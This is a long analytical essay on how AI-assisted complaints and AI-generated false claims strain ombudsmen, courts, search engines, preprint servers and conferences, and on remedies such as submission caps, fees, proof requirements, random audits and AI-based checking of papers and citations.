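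Ombudsmen explain the rise in complaints differently. Paula Sussex, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, told a House of Commons committee that AI tools were driving demand and that her staff could see it in their casework. She also mentioned the quality of public services and people's trust in them. The Public Services Ombudsman for Wales blamed pressure on public services for its increase, and noted that it now gets three times as many complaints as it did 20 years ago, a period that mostly predates chatbots. The number of complaints that six British public service ombudsmen considered had already risen by between 16% and 42% from 2022–23 to 2024–25, according to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape*.

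Chen (2026) reports in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* that complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had risen fivefold by September 2026 because ordinary people were using AI to file them. The Bureau received about 1.3 million complaints in 2022 and about 3.2 million in 2024, according to its annual reports. A fivefold rise by 2026 is possible given these totals, but they don't confirm it.

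The figures cast doubt on AI as the explanation for the increase, at least for the earlier years. The study of AI-assisted writing in the Bureau's complaints estimated that chatbots had helped with about 18% of the text by August 2024. Even if nobody would have sent the AI-assisted complaints without AI, the other 82% would still come to about 2.6 million, twice the total for 2022. Most of the complaints concerned credit reports, and credit-repair companies were sending disputes about those in bulk long before ChatGPT.

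### Five billion requests to Google

Copyright owners automated their objections years before individuals could. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, they can ask a search engine to stop listing a page that infringes their rights, and a search engine that complies promptly avoids liability. In 2025 Google Search processed requests to remove more than five billion web addresses, or about 10,000 a minute, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. Link-Busters, which works for large book publishers, submitted 3.2 billion of those addresses.

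| What Google did with the addresses | Share |
|---|---|
| Removed them from search results | about 54% |
| Had not indexed them, and blocked them in advance | about 35% |
| Had already received a request for the same address | 8% |
| Took no action | about 3% |

More than 1.7 billion of the requests concerned pages that Google had never listed. Pirate sites keep moving to new addresses, and the publishers' software finds or predicts those addresses before Google does. Google then adds the pages to a blocklist so that they won't appear later.

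This is the closest existing example of what AI might do for every wronged party. The publishers notice nearly every copy on the sites they watch, object with almost no effort, and usually succeed, but the pirates carry on. The three most reported sites still belong to Anna's Archive, a search engine for pirated books. A high correction rate deters cheats only if being corrected hurts them, and these pirates lose only a link that software can replace for almost nothing.

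A flood of complaints can also create new victims. People can't review all 14 million addresses that Google is asked to remove each day, so software probably approves most requests unless something looks wrong. Senders have asked Google to remove pages from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and government websites. TorrentFreak says that Google usually spots such errors when the site is well known. If one removal in a thousand were wrong, that would be 2.7 million pages in a year. A removal request, much like a Content ID claim on YouTube, is itself a claim that stands unless someone objects, but the owner of a small website may never notice the removal because the page is still online and only the visitors from Google have gone.

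### Grievances heard and hearings delayed

The surge in complaints could be a good sign, because AI may be helping people report harm that previously went unreported. The 1980 survey of American households found that most grievances never reached a court and that people with a discrimination complaint seldom asked for any remedy. Many such people presumably had valid complaints. The large share of first-time plaintiffs in the federal courts fits this interpretation, as does the success rate in benefit appeals, which has so far stayed steady. Cohen-Sasson adds that having a court consider a complaint has some value even to a person who loses.

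The other interpretation is that weak complaints now take up time that strong ones need. Judges dismissed about 1.6 flagged complaints for every one that avoided dismissal, compared with 1.2 for the rest, which is a moderate increase in wasted reading. The interim relief applications are worse, because judges consider them ahead of other cases and almost all of them fail.

Both can be true of the same institution, and the outcome then depends on how many cases it completes. The Welsh ombudsman closed 29% more complaints in the year that complaints rose by 29%, so the extra complainants didn't push others out. The employment tribunals completed fewer claims as more arrived. Unless a larger share of the decided claims succeeded, fewer workers won a remedy than the year before. One lawyer told Scottish Legal News that tribunals may not hear some claims until 2030 or later. A worker with a strong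 case may accept a poor settlement to avoid that wait, which benefits an employer who has behaved badly. As with the imaginary photograph register, hearing capacity limits how many cases are decided, and better-written objections don't increase that capacity.

### Where nobody has been wronged

Nearly all of these surges began with a decision given directly to the person it affected. The sacked worker knows she has lost her job, the benefit claimant has a letter refusing the money, and the homeowner has a tax valuation with his address on it. In each case the wronged party has already noticed and needs the chatbot only to help with objecting, which is the part of the correction rate that AI has clearly improved.

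A chatbot can't do the same for content with no specific wronged party, such as an invented drug trial, because nobody brings the chatbot a complaint. Automatic searching doesn't help either, since Link-Busters can only find copies of books that a publisher already owns.

More complaints may even make such claims harder to catch. An office that must answer every letter has fewer staff left for inspection.

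Letting strangers object would allow false claims to be corrected even when they have no victim, as happens when sleuths report suspicious papers. But when objecting takes little effort, strangers with bad motives can do it too. Schmitz and colleagues' collection includes organised campaigns that filed large numbers of challenges to American voters' registrations. Some states let one voter challenge another's registration without having suffered any harm. An official then has to look into each challenge, and an eligible voter may have to prove that she is entitled to vote.

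## Remedies and the evidence for them

AI weakens correction by objection in two ways, and few remedies deal with both. It increases the number of claims, and an institution that receives ten times as many needs either fewer claims or more capacity. It also produces false claims that wrong nobody, so someone other than a victim has to look for them.

| Remedy | Effect on volume | Effect on missing wronged parties | Main cost |
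|---|---|---|---|
| Let more people object | Adds complaints | Helps if strangers can find evidence | Opportunistic complaints |
| Make claims dearer | Reduces claims | Little | Deters honest people with little money |
| Make claimants prove their claims | Reduces claims somewhat | Helps if the proof is hard to fake | Extra work for honest claimants |
| Inspect without waiting | None, unless penalties are high | Helps | Staff time and wrongful findings |
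| Check claims with AI | Adds capacity | Helps with errors visible in the text | False accusations |

### Letting more people object

Anyone except a patent's owner can ask the US Patent Office to cancel it through inter partes review, even without a dispute with the owner. Congress created this process in 2011 to replace the procedure that Lemley said almost nobody used. Companies have filed more than a thousand petitions in most years since, but usually after the owner had sued them. Official fees alone are more than $40,000 and lawyers cost far more, so few people challenge a patent that doesn't threaten them.

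Some charities challenge patents on the public's behalf. In 2013 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights charity, raised money from the public to challenge a patent whose owner was demanding payment from podcasters. The Patent Office cancelled the disputed parts in 2015. If the foundation had lost, it probably couldn't have appealed. In 2014 an appeals court dismissed an appeal by Consumer Watchdog, another charity, because it had no personal stake in the stem cell patent it opposed.

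False trademark applications are closer to content that wrongs no one in particular. A business normally has to show that it sells something under a name before it can register the name in the United States, and some applicants send doctored photographs of products that don't exist. Since December 2021, anyone can pay $400 to ask the Patent and Trademark Office to cancel a registration for a name its owner never used, and they don't have to show that it harmed them. Each petition covers one registration. In August 2025, after investigating a foreign filing firm, the Office ended more than 52,000 applications and registrations in a single order.

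When harm is spread across many people, those who have the right to object may still have no reason to use it. The US False Claims Act gives them a reason by letting a person who knows that somebody has cheated the federal government sue on its behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the proceeds. In the year to September 2024 whistleblowers filed 979 such suits, a record at the time. Whistleblower cases accounted for more than $2.4 billion of the $2.9 billion that the government recovered under the Act that year.

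Two of these cases concerned research. Duke University paid $112.5 million in 2019 over grant applications that relied on a researcher's fabricated lung data. Joseph Thomas, her former colleague, brought the case and received $33.75 million. In December 2025 the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston agreed to pay $15 million over grants linked to papers with reused images. Sholto David, who brought that case, had never worked there. He found the images by reading published papers and received about $2.6 million.

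The Act applies only to claims on federal money, so it doesn't reach a paper that a doctor abroad bought to get a promotion. It also rewards only people who can find evidence. Thomas had worked near the person who made up the data, and David could see that pictures had been reused. Someone who invents a trial alone with a language model has no colleagues to report him and no need to reuse a picture. The rewards may not last, since a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that letting private people sue on the government's behalf is unconstitutional. Other courts have upheld the practice.

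Rewards also attract opportunists. Until 2011 anyone could sue a company that put a false patent number on a product and keep half of a fine of up to $500. In December 2009 an appeals court ruled that the fine applied to each item, and hundreds of suits followed, many over patents that had merely expired. One patent lawyer had already sued the Solo Cup Company over more than 21 billion cup lids, for a theoretical penalty of over $10 trillion. He lost because the company hadn't meant to deceive anyone. Congress then abolished the reward.

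Generative AI would make rewards for reporting false claims easier to abuse. If a journal paid strangers $500 for every fabricated paper they reported, someone could generate papers, submit them under invented names and then collect the reward for reporting them.

Geddes (2025), in *The New Art Forgers*, would give standing to a narrower group, artists whose names appear on work they didn't make. In 2023 the illustrator Tomer Hanuka found 400 AI-generated images in his style on sale under his name. Copyright doesn't protect a style, so he had no copyright claim unless an image closely resembled one of his pictures. The Lanham Act bans false statements about where goods come from, but in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003) the US Supreme Court limited claims under that ban to the makers of physical goods. Geddes wants Congress to overturn that decision so that copyright owners can sue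 over false credit, though not over imitation of their style.

The Court feared that such claims would become a "mutant copyright law" and let owners control works whose copyright had expired. A statute that covered only false names would carry less of that risk than one that required credit for every source.

It is also unclear how much protection artists now lack. A court might treat the sellers Hanuka found differently from Dastar, because Dastar sold someone else's television series as its own, whereas the sellers were passing off other images as his. Noti-Victor argues in *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship* that trademark law and the right of publicity (a person's control over commercial use of their identity) can already be used against works that mimic an artist's voice or likeness.

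Geddes's proposal would help people who already have a grievance. It would not affect a picture sold under the name of an artist who doesn't exist. If using a real artist's name became riskier, sellers would have another reason to invent an artist.

### Making claims dearer

A fee, a deposit or a cap applies to every claim, so an institution can use one without knowing which claims are false. On 1 October 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each person to two new submissions a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) called the limit a stopgap. Before AI, the time needed to write a paper kept numbers down, and arXiv's volunteer moderators had to restrain only the few people who submitted far more than usual. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They nearly doubled again in the next two years,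 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that month's papers led to almost 9,000 support requests.

In October, with the cap in force, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The total rose by 4.4%, compared with about a sixth between September and October 2024. Growth may have slowed, but a single month can't show whether the cap was responsible, because conference deadlines also affect monthly totals.

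The cap is easy to avoid. telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, points out that it applies to a paper's submitter, not to all its authors, so large collaborations can have different members submit. Five co-authors who took turns could post ten papers a month. The limit would barely affect a paper mill, because each of its many customers needs to submit only one paper. Since January arXiv has also required first-time submitters to get an endorsement from an established author in their field, which makes it harder to open accounts just to get round the limit.

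Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the amount of science entering the record each month to how much time volunteer moderators have. The cap slows down people who use AI and automated laboratories to finish honest work in days. Rejected papers also count towards it, so a moderator who wrongly rejects a paper uses up half of its author's monthly allowance.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, introduced several rules at once for its 2027 meeting. It had received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or many more if it did nothing. Its committee worried about authors who use AI to solve an important problem without understanding it and then can't answer basic questions about their own paper. Each author may now put their name on at most five submissions. The conference also publishes every submission with its authors'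 names and requires a video in which an author explains the work.

STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions, about double the usual number. There might have been more without the rules, since submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, tripled from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year. The limit of five submissions per author probably stops few people, because most researchers don't write that many STOC papers in a year. Publishing authors' names may matter more, since it makes a bad submission embarrassing and doesn't harm the author of a good one. But it works only on people who care what other theorists think of them, and the committee was worried about newcomers who may not.

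CVPR, a computer vision conference, lets each author submit up to 25 papers to its 2027 meeting, but only one of these may come from a team in which nobody has published enough to serve as a reviewer. This protects reviewers' time, but a team of beginners with two good ideas can submit only one.

The evidence on fees is better. In July 2013 the British government began charging workers up to £1,200 to bring an employment tribunal claim, and single claims (those brought by one worker) fell by about two-thirds. If the fees had mainly deterred weak claims, a larger share of the remaining ones should have succeeded, but the share fell. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court struck down the fees because they prevented people from enforcing their rights.

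A fee screens claims by how much they are worth to the claimant, and a false claim may be worth more than a true one. In the imaginary photograph register, a fee would have to exceed 100 to stop a cheat who enters generated pictures, and it would also stop an honest photographer whose entry is worth 50 to her. A deposit that the register returns unless it finds the claim false would be fairer to her. But when a false claim has no wronged party to object to it, the cheat gets his deposit back too, so deposits don't deter such claims unless the register also inspects entries.

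Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases of suspected flooding and found that governments had responded explicitly in 56% of them. In 14 cases, governments had made requests harder to submit. Japanese officials blocked submissions to a public consultation from certain internet addresses, and Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Such measures need little preparation, and they worked in earlier surges unrelated to AI.

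Fees and extra steps make access less fair because they deter poorer people and those who struggle with computers more than others. Many countries ban fees for welfare applications. These measures may also have little effect on organised campaigns, and limiting each person to one letter doesn't prevent someone from sending a 4,000-page letter. Some measures are more selective. In the Netherlands, where many homeowners object to official valuations, the government stopped intermediary firms from collecting fees on certain types of request, without charging the homeowners.

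Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to turn to fees and caps because little else is available once a surge has begun. They recommend preparing alternatives early, and digital identity is the one that most directly addresses volume. An agency that can verify who is applying can automatically limit applications per person. It can also fill in details it already holds, which makes applying easier for people entitled to help. But a digital identity system can take years to build, and it doesn't show whether what a verified person says is true.

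### Making claimants prove their claims

Courts in China have asked people who claim copyright in AI-assisted pictures to show how they made them. An institution that asked every claimant for evidence could refuse claims that came without any, even if nobody objected. In principle this deals directly with content that has no wronged party to object to it, but in practice it works only if the evidence is harder to invent than the claim.

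Disclosure is the least demanding requirement. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-generated text from papers for its 2026 meeting. For 2027 it will allow such text if authors disclose it and take full responsibility for the work, according to *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026). STOC also requires authors to disclose substantive use of AI, but not help with grammar or clarity.

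A disclosure rule depends on the honesty of people who may gain by hiding something. Noti-Victor gives two reasons why producers of films, books and music hide their use of AI. Many consumers value a work less if they believe a machine made it, and producers who disclose lose some of their copyright protection. In 2023 the director of the Marvel series *Secret Invasion* revealed that AI had generated the pictures in its opening credits, and the studio faced a public backlash. Another studio might reasonably decide not to disclose its use of AI.

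To change that incentive, Noti-Victor suggests the doctrine of copyright misuse. A court could refuse to enforce any of the copyright in a work if its owner had claimed AI-generated parts as human-made. At present an owner who is caught usually loses copyright only in those parts. The larger penalty would make hiding AI use riskier for owners who sue for copying, but it wouldn't affect those who never sue. Noti-Victor also discusses legislation, action by the FTC and voluntary schemes to certify human-made work.

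Provenance data record where a file came from. Under C2PA, a standard backed by Adobe, Microsoft and others, a camera can attach a cryptographic signature to each photograph, and anyone can later check whether the picture has changed. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and cancelled the certificates it had issued, after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture that had come from elsewhere. Better engineering can fix a flaw like that, but it is harder to stop someone from photographing a screen that displays a generated picture, which gives a misleading image a genuine signature. A missing signature doesn't prove much, because most cameras don't sign pictures and many websites remove the data.

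Journals can ask for raw research data. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and editor, examined 526 clinical trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* between 2017 and 2020. For 153 trials he had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient, and he judged that 67 of these trials (44%) contained false data. He identified false data in only six (2%) of the 373 trials without spreadsheets. The journal was more likely to ask for data when it was suspicious, so 44% is too high an estimate for trials in general. But the contrast suggests that most trials with false data look normal until somebody sees the patient data.

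Carlisle's signs included copied and pasted rows of numbers, which a model that generates each patient separately wouldn't leave. In 2023 three Italian eye researchers had GPT-4 invent a dataset in which one operation appeared to work better than another. The data looked plausible, but specialists who examined them for *Nature* found that many patients' names didn't match their recorded sex and that unusually many ages ended in 7 or 8. A cheat could tell a current model to avoid these mistakes, and could run the specialists' tests himself before submitting.

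Records are harder to forge when someone other than the claimant holds them. In a Danish experiment with more than 40,000 taxpayers, published in 2011, auditors found almost no evasion on income that employers or banks also reported to the tax office, but much more on income that only the taxpayer reported. Similarly, a journal would learn more by asking a hospital whether a trial took place there than by asking the researcher for more documents.

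Some government agencies also face a choice between detecting fake documents and getting documents directly from the issuer. Brazilian officials adopted software to detect AI-generated medical certificates in disability claims. That software will have to keep up with the programs that generate certificates. If doctors filed certificates directly with the agency, a convincing fake image would not help a claimant.

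A record made in advance is also harder to fake. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial publicly before they enrol the first patient. A fraudster can register an invented trial, but must do so long before the paper appears, and anyone who phones the hospital named in the record may discover the fraud.

A mathematics journal that asks for Lean code has no reason to worry that AI produced it, because a program can check the proof. Few claims outside mathematics can be checked this way, because no program can confirm from a text that an experiment happened.

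STOC's video is meant to show that the authors understand their paper. According to STOC's instructions, it should last 20 to 30 minutes and show at least one author, who may prepare the slides with AI but must give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. If the 99 committee members split the 1,665 videos evenly, each would spend about seven hours watching, but the committee doesn't require anyone to watch them. An author could also read out an explanation that a chatbot wrote. Answering live questions would be harder to fake but would take even more of the committee's time.

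Every such requirement also burdens honest people. Some photographers delete their drafts, and some researchers can't legally publish patients' data. An institution that treats missing evidence as proof of fraud penalizes these people along with the cheats.

### Inspecting without waiting

Inspection can mean screening every claim before accepting it, or auditing a random sample afterwards and punishing people who made false claims. Random audits deter cheats even if the institution examines few claims, as long as nobody can predict which ones.

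In the photograph register, where a false claim gained 100 or cost 1,000, cheating lost more than it gained on average once the register corrected more than 9.1% of false claims. The same threshold applies if auditors make the corrections without any objections. If the institution audits a share *a* of all claims, and each audit of a false claim has probability *d* of finding the truth, it corrects a share *ad* of the false ones. If every audit finds the truth, the institution has to audit just over 9.1% of claims. If audits catch only half of the false claims they examine, it has to audit 18.2%. The table repeats the calculation for weaker audits and for a penalty ten times as high.

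| Chance that an audit exposes a false claim | Share to audit, penalty 1,000 | Share to audit, penalty 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 18.2% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 36.4% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 9.9% |
| 5% | No share is enough | 19.8% |

Audits therefore need to be thorough as well as frequent. An auditor who only reads a paper will seldom recognise an invented trial. If such audits detected 5% of invented trials, the journal couldn't deter the cheat even by auditing every paper. Visiting the hospital would expose nearly every invented trial, but each visit is expensive.

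With random audits, a higher penalty can deter even cheats who register generated pictures, and it lets the institution examine fewer claims. This matters when volume grows, because the number of audits needed grows in proportion. At a penalty of 1,000, a register with 10,000 entries a month needs 910 perfect audits, and one with 100,000 entries needs 9,100.

A cheat who can open a new account under an invented name may never pay a high penalty. High penalties also make each mistaken finding worse for an honest person. If auditors wrongly find against 1% of the honest people they examine, then with a penalty of 1,000 and 9.1% of claims audited, about nine in 10,000 honest claimants would each lose 1,000. With a penalty of 10,000 and 1% of claims audited, only one in 10,000 would be penalized, but that person would lose 10,000.

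An experiment with more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia compared government audits with objections from villagers. The economist Benjamin Olken reported in 2007 that raising the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% reduced the share of spending that couldn't be accounted for by about eight percentage points. Inviting villagers to meetings where they could question the officials made little difference on average. The villagers were the victims, but each had lost very little. In the Danish tax experiment, too, people who had been audited reported more income the following year, as did people who received a letter threatening an audit.

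These findings come from audits of roads and taxes, where an auditor can measure the gravel or look up a bank account. They may not carry over to research papers, which journals hardly ever audit at random.

arXiv is trying a severe penalty for one kind of evidence. Authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains unchecked output from a language model, according to CERN Courier (2026). Moderators need "incontrovertible evidence", such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist or a leftover remark in which the chatbot tells the author to fill in the real numbers.

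Grove, in *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, reports doubts about whether arXiv can police the rule at its size. The rule may still deter careless authors, because checking references is quick and even a small chance of losing a year's access to arXiv should make it worthwhile. Authors who invent measurements have less to fear, because they can check their references and delete the chatbot's remarks, leaving no incontrovertible evidence in the text.

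### Using AI to check claims

If software can do the checking, inspection could grow as fast as the number of claims. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested how well it checks papers. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and had twelve AI systems review the papers. The errors included flipped signs in equations, percentages that added up to more than 100 and sources cited for the opposite of what they had found.

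The best system on the astrophysics papers was SKEPTHICAL, which the same researchers built. It runs code to check numbers, uses algebra software to check equations and fetches cited papers. It found 70.6% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and 76.7% in the machine learning papers. GPT-5.5 with long, detailed instructions found 61.3% and 81.1%, respectively. The worst systems, two small models trained to write or check reviews, found under 3%.

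Claude Code, a coding agent, found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors when the researchers only asked it for a referee's report, and 61.0% when they gave it the detailed instructions. An editor who types one sentence into a chatbot will therefore miss many errors. The test used models from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better.

The researchers measured false accusations on copies of the papers without planted errors. They counted the share of each system's objections that a panel of other AI models, helped by mechanical checks, judged clearly wrong. The share was under 10% for most systems, and for SKEPTHICAL it was 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning. Objections to mathematics were much less reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of them were wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

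SKEPTHICAL raised 205 objections to the 30 unaltered papers, about seven per paper, and 7 of the 205 were clearly wrong. At the same rates, it would raise about 288,000 objections to the 42,152 papers arXiv received in October, nearly 10,000 of them clearly wrong. Most of the rest would identify real or arguable faults, but arXiv's moderators couldn't read them all. The software would be more useful to authors, who could check the seven or so objections to their own paper before submitting.

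The test covered mistakes that a reader can find in a paper or its sources, and an invented trial needn't contain any. If a model writes a paper whose percentages add up and whose references exist, a checker may find fewer mistakes in it than in an honest but careless paper. People who fabricate papers can also run the checker themselves and fix whatever it finds.

Checking whether a reference exists should be simpler. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five tools on 104 references verified by hand, of which 71 were sound and 33 were invented or had serious faults, such as the wrong authors.

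| Tool | Faulty references found (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Even the most cautious tool, HalluCiteChecker, wrongly flagged 28% of the sound references and missed nearly half of the faulty ones. The references came from only three documents, so the rates may be quite different for others. Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors partly to faulty extraction of references from PDF files and gaps in the databases, and recommend checking every flag by hand.

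False alarms also matter more in ordinary papers, where invented references are rare. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) found 13 invented references among the 9,012 in 50 survey papers about language models, or 0.14%. At the rates in the table, RefChecker would catch nearly all 13 but would also flag about 4,600 sound references. An editor who acted on every flag would make more than 300 false accusations for each correct one.

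İlter had made this kind of mistake. The first version of the study, in January 2026, reported that 17% of the citations in the same papers led nowhere. It relied on software that read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray text had damaged the identifiers of real papers. The software had also extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers. When a reader questioned the numbers, İlter checked the authors' source files and found that none of the 939 flagged citations was invented. The corrected version appeared in November.

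The 13 invented references were hard to catch. Nine mixed details of real papers with made-up ones, for example by attaching a real paper's subject to authors who hadn't written it. Two of the nine carried the real paper's correct arXiv number, so a tool that only looked up the number would have approved them. Software that compared author names flagged two of the nine, and İlter found the others by reading the entries. Eleven of the 13 were in two papers, which suggests that an editor who finds one invented reference should read the rest of that paper's list.

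Some tests don't measure false accusations. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool that its developers tested on 100 references known to be fake, so a program that flagged every reference would have scored perfectly. Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem by estimating only the total number of invented references, without accusing any particular author.

Governments have started to use AI to handle the requests they receive. In 21 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, officials introduced AI tools in response to the surge in requests, nearly always for a single step such as sorting public comments. Laws in many countries limit how far software can decide a person's case. If a program wrongly rejects someone's benefit claim, that person becomes a wronged party who has to notice the mistake and object.
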